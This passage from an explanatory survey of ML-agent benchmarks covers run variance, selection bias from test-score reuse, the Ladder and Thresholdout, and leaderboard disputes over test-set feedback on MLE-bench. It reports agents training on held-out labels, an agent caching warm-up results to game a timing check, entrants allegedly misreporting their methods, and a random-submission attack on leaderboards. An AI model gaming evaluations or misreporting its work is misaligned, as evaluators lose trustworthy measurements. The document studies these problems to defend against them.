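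Three runs, the minimum that MLE-bench recommends, are too few for this task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairs of agents that used the same language model, matching every possible set of three runs from one agent with every possible set of three from the other. The agent with the lower long-run average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pair, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

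### How many runs a fair comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference $d$ with the usual significance threshold of 0.05, each side needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

runs, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $s = 0.0107$ and $d = 0.0095$, this gives about 20. Halving the difference quadruples the number. Agents using the same language model differed by less, so telling them apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose these differences after seeing the results, which probably makes the numbers too low for a new comparison. They recommend planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision.

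The design can detect a difference when there is one. In another 156 runs, the three agents used GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash. The average AUC rose by 0.0091 (7.1 standard errors). But someone who ran each model only once would still have preferred the smaller model 28% of the time.

The larger model also helped some agents more than others, raising pi's average by 0.0152 and OpenCode's by 0.0055. OpenCode had the highest average of the three agents with GLM-5.3 Flash, while pi had the highest with the other two models. Giving every agent the same language model therefore makes the comparison fair for that model, but the ranking may change with another. This is a good reason to test agents with at least two models, as Chen and colleagues did.

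The number of attempts should also be equal. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka simulated a user who makes three attempts and keeps the one that does best on the visible 2006 data, the median AUC on the hidden flights rose by 0.0081, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst combinations. An agent with three attempts would therefore often beat an equally good agent with one.

Checks showed that agents broke the rules in ten of the 312 runs in the main study. In five, the agent trained on the labelled 2006 flights that were meant only for checking progress. In the other five, it calculated features from the batch of flights it had to score. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study. Excluding all ten lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the spread of the averages.

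These results all come from one task, and the exact numbers depend on the data. When the researchers tested the same programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the original program remained. The variation between runs was still larger than the spread of the averages.

Benchmarks with many tasks need fewer runs, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, who ran coding agents ten times on 500 programming problems. In that study, about nine runs were enough to detect a difference of two percentage points, and about 36 to detect a difference of one point.

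The same formula gives a rough estimate for MLE-bench. In the rerun with Gemini 3 Pro, AIDE and AIRA-dojo each had a standard error of 2.5 percentage points over three runs, so single runs had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Confirming a 5.4-point difference would take about ten complete runs of each agent, or 18,000 hours of GPU time per agent at 24 hours per competition. Three runs are more than enough to confirm MARS's 18-point lead over AIRA-dojo. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on a standard deviation calculated from only three runs per agent.

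### AutoGluon's lead in AMLB

The ranking of packages was fairly stable under AMLB's equal conditions. Gijsbers and colleagues compared the packages on two-class tasks, tasks with more classes, regression tasks and all tasks together, with one-hour and four-hour limits. AutoGluon's most accurate configuration had the best average rank in almost all eight comparisons, and TPOT had the worst of any package. The packages between them were close. All except TPOT ranked above a tuned random forest, but only AutoGluon and LightAutoML did so by a significant margin every time.

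AutoGluon was always significantly better than the worst packages but generally not significantly better than the package in second place. The top two may still have differed in quality, because the test compares many tools at once and therefore requires a large gap in average rank, and 33 regression tasks provide limited evidence. On small two-class datasets with balanced classes, several other packages did better than AutoGluon.

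Extra time did little to help the other packages catch up with AutoGluon. Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that most packages were limited by the kinds of model they could build. AutoGluon trains some models on the predictions of others, a technique called stacking, and a package that cannot do this may never reach the same accuracy, however long it searches. AMLB can't confirm this because it compares whole packages.

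Gijsbers and colleagues stress that their results don't show which package is ultimately the best. They tested most packages as they were in June 2023 and used some results from September 2021. The packages mostly ran with default settings, and careful configuration might have improved some of them. The ranking also leaves out auto-sklearn 2, because its developers had probably used many of the benchmark's datasets to prepare it.

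Newer comparisons mostly agree that AutoGluon performs best. In the 2025 study of shorter time limits, it came first at every limit, well ahead of the best package from another developer.

Nick Erickson and colleagues chose AutoGluon as TabArena's reference for what a practitioner can easily achieve, and gave it four hours on eight processor cores. They found that combining different kinds of model, as AutoGluon does, gives the best results on tabular data. But TabArena compares AutoGluon with individual models, not with other AutoML packages, so it can't show whether FLAML or LightAutoML has caught up with AutoGluon. Erickson also led the development of AutoGluon, and TabArena uses AutoGluon's code to run its models.

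The repaired Orcetra comparison is the most recent and the only one in which AutoGluon does not lead. But AutoGluon ran there with weaker settings than in AMLB, which used AutoGluon's most accurate configuration, so the result is weak evidence that FLAML has caught up, even for very short runs.

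## Choosing by the test score: why repeated evaluation inflates results

A tool could read three kinds of information about its progress during a search, and benchmarks treat them differently.

| What the tool reads | Example from the *churn* task | Usual rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validation scores | The average AUC over five parts of the training rows | Allowed |
| Test inputs without labels | The 20 descriptive columns of the 500 test customers | Rules differ |
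| Test scores | The AUC on those 500 customers | Barred |

AMLB and MLE-bench give tools the test inputs, and a tool can learn from them. In pseudo-labelling, a technique popular on Kaggle, a model predicts the labels of unlabelled rows, then trains on those predictions as if they were true. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, agents running on two different language models came up with this technique independently. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight study, by contrast, barred agents from calculating features from the flights they had to score.

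Test scores are more dangerous because they contain information about the hidden labels, and even simply picking the best one causes selection bias.

### The best of 40 noisy scores

Suppose a tool tries $K$ candidates that all have the same true accuracy $\mu$. The test score of candidate $k$ is $\mu + \varepsilon_k$, where the noise $\varepsilon_k$ is independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the tool reports its best score, the result is too high by the average of the largest $\varepsilon_k$. For any positive number $t$,

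$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k \varepsilon_k]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max_k \varepsilon_k}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\varepsilon_k}\big] \;=\; K e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. The next one holds because the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

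$$\mathbb{E}[\max_k \varepsilon_k] \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln K}/\sigma$, where it equals

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln K}.$$

For a classifier with 75% accuracy and 6,000 test rows, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 6000}$, or 0.56 percentage points. With 40 candidates, $\sqrt{2 \ln 40}$ is 2.72, so the formula gives a selection bias of about 1.5 points. The tool would report roughly 76.5%, although none of its candidates is better than 75%. The formula gives slightly too high a value for small $K$, and the average bias for 40 independent scores is actually about 1.2 points.

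The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 60 raises it from 1.4 points to 1.6. The number of test rows matters much more. With 500 rows instead of 6,000, the same 40 candidates would produce a bias of 5.3 points. A longer time limit also increases the bias, because the tool can try more candidates. A tool that selects on test data will therefore seem to benefit from extra computing time even if its search finds nothing better.

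Validation scores have the same bias, but the harness scores the winner again on separate rows.

### Shared test rows

In practice, the noise in the candidates' scores is correlated, because the harness scores every candidate on the same rows. If the test set contains many difficult customers, all the scores drop together. This shared noise cannot change which candidate comes first, and on average it leaves the best score unchanged.

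If any two candidates' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, only a share $1-\rho$ of the variance is specific to each candidate, and the bias becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{2 \ln K}.$$

With a correlation of 0.96, for example, the bias is a fifth as large, and the 1.5 points above become 0.3.

*Winning by Peeking* measured the effect in the repaired runs of Orcetra. For each dataset, Zhang and Zhao compared the best test score in an initial group of candidates with the test score of the candidate that the validation data would have chosen from that group. Across 58 classification datasets, the average difference was 0.11 accuracy points after two candidates, 0.13 after ten and 0.27 after 80. The formula for independent noise, applied separately to each dataset with 40 candidates, had given an average of 1.30 points.

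The measured bias is about a fifth of the predicted one, and shared rows probably explain much of the difference. But the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the formula compares the best score with the average candidate's, while Zhang and Zhao compared it with the score of a candidate that was already a good choice. The searches were also shorter than the formula assumed, with a median of 16 candidates, and few reached 80.

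The gains also varied a lot around the average. In a closely related comparison on 79 datasets, selecting on validation data found a candidate with the best test score about two thirds of the time, so selecting on test data gained nothing in those cases. On one dataset, it gained 3.25 points. Even small gains can decide a win, because Orcetra's median lead over the better of its two rivals on classification datasets was only 0.10 points in the original comparison.

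### When each score shapes the next candidate

So far, the candidates did not depend on the test scores. If someone fixes $K$ classifiers in advance and scores them on $n$ test rows, the chance that any of the scores is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2K e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The number of rows needed for a given accuracy therefore grows only with the logarithm of $K$, so a moderately sized test set can safely score thousands of fixed classifiers.

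This guarantee no longer applies if the tool uses earlier test scores to design later candidates. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how badly it can fail with an attack on a competition leaderboard. Suppose the leaderboard uses $n$ hidden labels, each 0 or 1, and publishes the error rate of every submission. The attacker ignores the data and does the following:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random labels.
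2. Read the published error rate of each list.
3. Keep the lists with an error rate of 50% or less.
4. For each row, submit the label that most of the remaining lists contain.

Each list that survives step 3 is right on slightly more than half of the leaderboard's rows. With 4,000 rows, the average advantage over 50% is about 0.6 percentage points. The majority vote combines these small advantages, so the final submission beats 50% by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

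The table shows what this means for 4,000 leaderboard rows. The figures for the best single list come from the selection-bias formula, and those for the majority vote from a normal approximation.

| Random lists submitted | Leaderboard accuracy of the best single list | Leaderboard accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy on new rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 400 | 52.7% | 57.1% | 50% |
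| 1,600 | 53.0% | 63.9% | 50% |

The score from picking the best list soon levels off, while the score from the majority vote keeps rising. Rounding the published scores helps only if it is very coarse. Kaggle rounded to five decimals, but the attack works as long as the published scores are accurate to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 percentage points here.

An AutoML package would not submit random labels, but many packages combine their best candidates into an ensemble. Choosing the ensemble's members by their test scores would be similar to steps 3 and 4, even if nobody intended to cheat.

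### The Ladder

Kaggle protects its final results by ranking entrants on a separate set of rows, but the public leaderboard can still mislead them during the competition. Blum and Hardt proposed a different leaderboard, the Ladder. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 0.01, and publishes a new score only if a submission improves on the entrant's previous best by more than one step. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score.

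| Submission | Error on the leaderboard rows | Error it has to beat | Published score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.250 | None | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.246 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.243 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The entrant never finds out whether a submission was slightly better or slightly worse than the one before. Since the published error rate can only fall from 1 to 0 in steps of at least 0.01, it can change only about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. This limits the number of possible feedback histories, and so the number of different classifiers the entrant could submit in response. Blum and Hardt then apply the bound for fixed classifiers to all of them at once.

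With a suitable step size, they prove that the published score very probably stays within a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true error of the best submission so far. The number of submissions $k$ now appears only inside a logarithm. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt also show that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even for classifiers that somebody fixed in advance.

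The guarantee is deliberately limited to the best submission so far because, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no practical algorithm can accurately score many more than $n^2$ submissions that depend on earlier scores.

The guarantee is also weak for test sets of ordinary size. With 4,000 rows, $n^{-1/3}$ is about 0.063, before the constant and the logarithm are included. An organiser could not use this bound to certify differences of one point, and leaderboard entries often differ by less. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness to the method and improved the rate to $n^{-0.4}$, or about 0.036 here.

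For practical use, Blum and Hardt designed a version that sets its own step size. It compares the new submission row by row with the previous best and publishes the score if the improvement exceeds $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If two classifiers differ in correctness on 4% of 4,000 rows, the required improvement is about 0.3 percentage points. This version has no proven guarantee, but it resisted the attack in simulations. Even when they adapted the attack to the Ladder, the published score was no further from the true score than the best of the same number of random lists would be.

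They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on predicting the quality of photographs. The Ladder changed the order of only a few of the top ten teams, and the differences between those teams were too small to be significant. The replay is good evidence that the Ladder does not distort the results of an honest competition. It could not show whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, because the entrants had hardly overfitted the original leaderboard.

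The Ladder assumes one account per entrant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of rows the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Many agents that share their results would cause the same problem if each had its own Ladder.

For an automated search, the main drawback of the Ladder is the loss of detail. Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary search use the scores of weak candidates as well as strong ones, but the Ladder would give most candidates the same score.

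### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method that can give some information about every candidate. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, has access to the training data and to a holdout set that the tool cannot see. It needs a threshold, an amount of noise and a budget of corrections. When the tool asks for a candidate's accuracy, Thresholdout does the following:

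1. It calculates the accuracy on the training data and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than the threshold, with some random noise added, it returns the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04, a candidate with 80% accuracy on the training data and 79% on the holdout set would normally get the answer 80%. The tool could have calculated this itself, so the only new information is that the candidate has not overfitted much. A candidate with 90% on the training data and 79% on the holdout set would get an answer close to 79%, which would use up one correction.

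The noise makes the answers depend very little on any single holdout row, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that, until the budget runs out, all the answers are very probably close to the candidates' true accuracy. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size.

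One test of Thresholdout used 10,000 training rows and 10,000 holdout rows, each with 10,000 columns of random numbers and a randomly assigned label. The simulated analyst kept the columns whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data. With an ordinary holdout set, this classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In another test, 20 of the columns were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

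These experiments used less noise than the proof requires. Using the proof's constants directly would take about 70 million holdout rows to guarantee, with 95% probability, that 1,000 answers are all within five points of the truth when the budget allows ten corrections. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's values aren't meant for direct use, so anyone who runs Thresholdout on a dataset of ordinary size has to rely on experiments like theirs.

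Thresholdout also works badly for tools that try many flexible models. A flexible model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still predict well, so its training accuracy will usually be far above its holdout accuracy. Each model with such a gap uses up a correction, and a search over random forests could exhaust the budget within minutes. AMLB and MLE-bench avoid these problems by returning no test scores. This is simpler and leaks nothing about the test data, but the tool has only its own validation data to guide its choices.

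### How much harm reuse has done

Researchers have reused some test sets for years without either safeguard. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) checked the consequences for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small labelled images. They built a new test set by following the original procedure, and the accuracy of many models fell by 4% to 10%.

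Years of tuning to the old test images probably did not cause this drop. If they had, recent models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had seen the most test scores, but recent models with high accuracy lost less. The same team repeated the exercise with ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell again, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning to the test set had not caused the drop.

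Kaggle offers a more direct test, since entrants see their scores on one set of rows during a competition and Kaggle ranks them on another set at the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared results on the two sets in more than 100 competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, which they call somewhat surprising.

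Blum and Hardt had already suggested a reason. Entrants who use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest submission is clearly better than their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule on their own. Testing models on the same rows probably helps too, because similar models make similar mistakes.

This is strong evidence that ordinary reuse by people does little damage to rankings. It applies less clearly to automated search, for several reasons:

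- **Number of scores.** In the photo competition, 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, or about nine each. Orcetra evaluated a median of 16 candidates in about a minute and as many as 564.
- **Use of small differences.** A person may ignore a gain in the fourth decimal place or suspect that it is noise. A search program normally accepts any improvement, which is exactly what the Ladder is designed to prevent.
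- **Size of the test set.** CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, while MLE-bench's kidney competition has three.
- **Unexpected shortcuts.** A language-model agent can write its own programs, so it could carry out something like Blum and Hardt's attack if the harness returned test scores without limit.

None of this proves that automated search overfits more. The best direct measurement, from Orcetra, found a small average bias, but its search learns little from its scores. An agent that redesigns its whole approach after each score might overfit much more.

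Some benchmarks allow repeated scoring despite this risk. In NatureBench, agents try to match or beat the results of published scientific papers, and they can request scores from the evaluation service as often as they like. A task counts as a success if the best score at any point in the run beats the published result by a set margin. The margin gives some protection against lucky scores, but it stays the same however many scores an agent requests.

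### Validation-chosen and best-on-test submissions

An agent that never sees test scores must choose its final submission by validation score. Researchers can later check how much better it would have done by choosing on the test set. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by AIRA-dojo's developers that this would have raised AIRA-dojo's medal rate on MLE-bench by 9 to 13 percentage points.

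*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* made the same comparison for five ways of organising a 24-hour search, using the language model GLM 5.2 on 29 competitions. Each score is the average percentage of human entries that the method beat.

| Search method | Chosen by validation score | Best on the hidden test set | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
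| Short sessions, each improving the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Short sessions, each improving the best solution so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Short sessions that balance promising and little-tried solutions | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent short sessions | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The best solution from the independent sessions was about as good as the best from the single long session, but the independent sessions' validation scores were much less reliable for identifying it. The paper suggests that this is because each session splits its training data differently. One session's validation set may be easier than another's, so their scores are not comparable, whereas a single session can use the same split throughout.

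Part of the gap is luck, however. The best score on the hidden test set is the highest of several noisy scores, so it overstates how good the best submission is. Independent sessions may also produce more varied solutions, whose scores are less correlated, and this increases the selection bias. The gap is therefore an upper limit on what an agent could gain by choosing better, and nobody has measured how much of it is real.

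Medal rates can exaggerate the gap because a small difference in score may decide a medal. The single long session won medals in 59.4% of attempts, and would have won them in 62.5% if the submission with the best test score had been chosen each time. In a smaller experiment on 14 competitions, three agents worked in parallel and sent each other messages. Their medal rate was 33.3% with the submission chosen by validation score and 53.0% with the one that scored best on the test set. The uncertainty is large with so few competitions, but the intervals for the two rates don't overlap.

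The paper also tried three ways of reducing the gap for independent sessions, with a limit of 12 hours.

| Change | Chosen by validation score | Best on the hidden test set | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict instructions on validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Validation labels hidden from the agent | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| All sessions start from one simple solution and its validation split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

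A common starting point reduced the gap the most, but mainly because the best solutions were worse. The submissions the agents chose were no better than before. A small gap therefore does not by itself show that an agent is good, and the final score on the test set remains the better measure.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed an agent, AIRA2, to address this problem. Before the search starts, their system divides the labelled data into three parts. The agents train on 80% of the rows and can see those labels. The system uses another 10% to score candidates during the search, and the agents see only the scores. It keeps the last 10% for choosing the final submission, so the search cannot overfit those rows. A separate program calculates every score, which stops an agent from reporting a wrong one, whether through a bug or on purpose.

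With this arrangement, AIRA2 beat an average of 81.5% of human entries across 30 MLE-bench competitions after 24 hours, and 83.1% after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent and faulty scoring, rather than memorisation of the validation data, had caused most of the apparent overfitting in earlier agents. If they are right, agents with reliable validation scores can search for much longer without any test scores.

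The experiment with hidden validation labels offers only weak support for this. The gap fell from 5.4 to 4.5 points, a drop well within the margin of error, and the chosen submissions did slightly worse, perhaps because the agents had fewer rows to train on. AIRA2 loses 20% of its labelled rows in the same way. That matters little in a competition with a million rows, but much more in one like the kidney task, where the agent has only five labelled images.

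## Search methods that depend on the evaluator, and the dispute on MLE-bench

Evolutionary program search depends on evaluation feedback more than most methods. A language model repeatedly rewrites programs, an evaluator scores each new version, and the scores determine which versions are kept. Google DeepMind made the approach well known with FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025, which searched for mathematical constructions and faster algorithms. Some agents on the MLE-bench leaderboard use the same approach to search for programs that train a predictive model.

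### One generation

Suppose a search for the *churn* task has three programs in its population, with AUCs of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.85. One generation works like this:

1. The search picks one of the programs as a parent.
2. It sends the parent's code and score to the language model and asks for a better version, the child.
3. The child trains a model and writes its predictions to a file.
4. The evaluator scores the file.
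5. The child joins the population with its score, and the search may drop the weakest program.

A common rule for step 1 is Boltzmann selection, which picks program $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where $s_i$ is the program's score and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.02, the best of the three programs becomes the parent 77% of the time, the second 17% and the weakest 6%. At 0.1, the chances are much more even, at 43%, 32% and 26%.

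The scores therefore affect both the search and the final choice. If the best program reached 0.85 partly by luck, most of the next children still descend from it. Because they inherit its code and the evaluator scores them on the same rows, the same luck can inflate their scores.

### When the score is the goal

Whether this does any harm depends on what the evaluator measures.

| Task | What the evaluator checks | Can the search read the score freely? |
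| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort 16 numbers with few comparisons | Every case that matters | Yes |
| Pack shapes into the smallest square | Overlaps and the size of the square | Yes |
| Make a program run faster | Running time on some inputs | Yes, if the inputs change |
| Predict which customers leave | Accuracy on a sample of customers | Only if other customers decide the final score |

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. If a network for 16 numbers correctly sorts all 65,536 sequences of 16 zeros and ones, it will sort any 16 numbers. A search can use this test any number of times without making the result less reliable, because a network that passes cannot fail on any other input.

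Running time is less straightforward to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to speed up a routine that balances the load inside a neural network. The harness ran the routine three times to warm up, then timed it on the same inputs. The agent's program stored its results during the warm-up and looked them up in about 0.009 milliseconds during the timed run. The harness could have prevented this by timing the routine on new inputs.

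In the customer task, the 500 test customers stand in for future ones. A search guided by scores on those 500 can find a program that works well for them but not for other customers. Most MLE-bench competitions are prediction tasks of this type.

### LoongFlow's entry

In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (February 2026), the GitHub user hundredwz asked the maintainers of MLE-bench to add LoongFlow, an open-source agent framework, to the leaderboard. LoongFlow had won medals in an average of 62.7% of the competitions across three runs.

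Another user, AtrixTang, had read the code and objected. In every round, LoongFlow graded its predictions against the real test answers and used the score to guide its evolutionary search. AtrixTang called this data leakage, equivalent to training on the test set, because a longer run extracts more information from the hidden labels. Kaggle entrants must choose their submissions without seeing their private scores, and MLE-bench tries to reproduce this. AtrixTang added that LoongFlow's team had already acknowledged the practice elsewhere. hundredwz did not respond to the charge in the thread.

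A third user, JunnHuo, pointed out that if a team keeps its code secret, nobody can tell whether its agent does the same. JunnHuo suggested leaderboard columns showing whether the code is public and whether the method avoids test-set feedback. AtrixTang replied that a label would not make the method valid, and asked for a separate "Oracle / Skyline" track. Joe Needham, one of the maintainers, answered that entrants did not have to publish their code or full methods, but the leaderboard already had a column for public code. He merged the entry into the main table on 20 February.

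The maintainers soon marked LoongFlow and Disarray, the entry with the highest medal rate, for "known leakage". According to the leaderboard's footnote, this mark means that an entry used leaked test labels, although the complaint about LoongFlow concerned test scores. By late March, the maintainers had moved both entries to a separate table of additional submissions. Disarray's team had reported using test-set feedback, which could explain the entry's lead. The team had published no code showing how the agent used this feedback, so outsiders cannot check whether it does.

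### Issue 138

In the second half of March, a critic of the separation went through the published code and papers of every entry they could find, then opened issue 138 on MLE-bench's GitHub page. They alleged that at least two agents in the main table also used test results.

| Agent | Medal rate | Use of test results, according to issue 138 | Table in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disarray | 77.8% | Reported by its team, details unknown | Separate |
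| FM-Agent | 43.6%, 59.6% and 64.4% | Scores and medals guide the search | Main |
| LoongFlow | 62.7% | Scores guide the search | Separate |
| Leeroo | 50.7% | The run stops after a medal | Main |

The most serious allegation concerned FM-Agent, also known as Famou-Agent, which had three entries, including the top one in the main table. According to the critic, its public repository contained only one evaluator for MLE-bench, written for the competition on insulting comments. The code quoted in the issue grades each candidate on the test set and calculates its fitness as

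$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}} + m,$$

where $s$ is the test score, with its sign flipped if lower is better, and $m$ is 0 for no medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term is always below 1, so any candidate with a medal beats every candidate without one. If the bronze threshold were an AUC of 0.91, a program scoring 0.90 would have a fitness of 0.711 and one scoring 0.91 would have 1.713.

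FM-Agent's team had told the maintainers the opposite, that the agent used "feedback solely from an independently partitioned validation set". The critic replied that no published code supported this and that somebody had emptied the repository on 15 March, although earlier copies survived.

The quoted code is good evidence that one version of FM-Agent could search on test scores, but weaker evidence about the leaderboard runs, for which the team may have used a different evaluator. Two of the three entries came from FM-Agent 2.0, and a rival entrant said in another thread that the link for the top entry led to version 1.

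Leeroo's case involves less test information, and the facts aren't disputed, since its developers describe the rule in their paper. Stopping at the first medal can still raise the medal rate. If a mediocre solution has a 10% chance of crossing the medal threshold by luck, and the agent tries ten such solutions whose chances are independent, it has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of at least one medal. In practice the solutions are scored on the same test rows, so the effect is smaller. But an agent without test-set feedback has to pick one of the ten, and it may pick one that misses.

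The critic also argued that the maintainers' policy rewarded secrecy. Of the 28 entries in the main table, only 15 had published a complete implementation, eight had published parts, and five had published neither code nor a paper. The maintainers treated entries that nobody could check as compliant but moved two teams that had been open about their methods. This gave teams a reason to withhold their methods, though disclosure did not always lead to removal, since Leeroo was in the main table.

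The critic wanted to return to a single table, with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback. Entries in the main table already differed widely in hardware, and some used agents that searched the web for solutions.

### Cobra Agent, Orze and the pause

Another entry shows how hard it is to check a claim that an agent did not use test scores as feedback. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung submitted Cobra Agent, which would have taken first place. The team said that it chose every submission by cross-validation and that no test scores guided the agent. The team did not plan to release the agent's code or logs, but after other users pressed for evidence, it published programs the agent had written for five competitions.

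On 12 April, a user called snl3576 found in the published files that Cobra Agent's validity check used `mlebench grade-sample`. This MLE-bench command, which is separate from the validation server, returns the score and the medal thresholds. BenMyoung answered that the check discarded the output and told the agent only whether the file was valid. The agent had used the check five times or fewer in some runs and more than 20 times in others.

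The published part of the check fits this explanation, but the team has not released the function that runs the command or the logs that would show what the agent saw. Nobody in the thread showed that the agent had received a score, and the team could not prove that it hadn't without releasing more of its system.

The maintainers then stopped accepting entries. On 14 May, warlockee (2026) wrote in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* that submissions had been on hold since a note of 24 April. BenMyoung was also waiting for new criteria. None of these threads contains the criteria or a ruling on FM-Agent or Leeroo.

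Researchers have since differed on whether to take comparison scores from the public leaderboard. *ScienceFlow* still did so in August 2026, while *Praxist* (2026) compared its system only with runs on its developers' own machines.

### A separate table or more columns?

Separation keeps the score meaningful, because test-set feedback can raise a model's score without improving how it works on new data, whereas a faster GPU can help an agent build a model that does work better on new data. The critic in issue 138 argued that, without experiments, nobody can say that feedback matters more than a sevenfold difference in computing power. That is a fair point about the size of the effects, but a score that the agent has optimised is still not directly comparable with one that it has never seen.

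The maintainers can separate entries only if they know which ones used test scores. On MLE-bench they often can't tell, because the preparation scripts create the test labels on the entrant's own computer. Any team can grade as many candidates as it likes without this showing on the leaderboard.

With columns, nobody has to rule on every entry, and a column can include the answer "unable to verify", as the critic's own table does. This is more honest than treating secret methods as compliant. But a column still relies on what teams report, and it does not show how many points test-set feedback added.

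warlockee reported that Orze won medals in 20 of 22 competitions in MLE-bench's easiest group and listed each result. The list leaves out the taxi-fare competition, in which Orze won no medal, supposedly because of a fault in the grader. It includes a gold medal in *Spaceship Titanic*, which is not in the official group. Readers can correct the score only because the list is public. With the official 22 competitions, and no medal for taxi fares, Orze would have 19 medals, or 86.4% instead of 90.9%.

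The entry also includes a statement that Orze's scaffold did not expose test signals to the agent "during rollouts" (while it was working). That statement could still be true if developers compared several versions of an agent on the test set and submitted the best. A better statement would cover every choice that affected the submitted result.

The two remedies work best together, with a separate table for entries known to use test scores and columns for everything else. A third option is to check the runs. After a team changed the time limits, Terminal-Bench (2025), another agent leaderboard, replaced the team's score with a footnote until it resubmitted. Terminal-Bench also added a checklist for approving entries and planned optional validation for agents whose results others could reproduce. For MLE-bench, a rerun would be the most convincing check, but expensive.

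### Tuning on feedback or inferring the answers

An agent may use feedback heavily without doing anything wrong. Shao and colleagues developed a method, HackDetect, for deciding when a shortcut has made a score misleading. They call unintended access to such a shortcut an exposure, and they distinguish five sources:

| Source of exposure | What the agent can use | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer source | A public solution | An agent copied a software fix from the project's public history |
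| Hidden state | Files or settings meant to stay hidden | The test labels for a board-game task were readable |
| Generation mechanism | Patterns in how the task was made | The order of the variables revealed which ones caused others |
| Interaction feedback | Answers inferred from the evaluator's responses | Error messages for each case revealed the hidden targets |
| Evaluation pipeline | Faults in the timing or scoring | An empty summary received full marks |

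An exposure alone does not make a result invalid. HackDetect looks for evidence that the agent used the shortcut and that the grader gave credit for the result. An evaluator can also produce a misleading score by itself, as with the empty summary. If a fair score for the same task exists, the inflation is

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score without it.

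Under these rules, an agent may tune its work using scores that the benchmark deliberately provides. The result is misleading if evidence shows that the agent fitted the graded labels directly or gained from another shortcut. One such shortcut is inferring the hidden answers from the evaluator's responses, even if the agent never opens a forbidden file.

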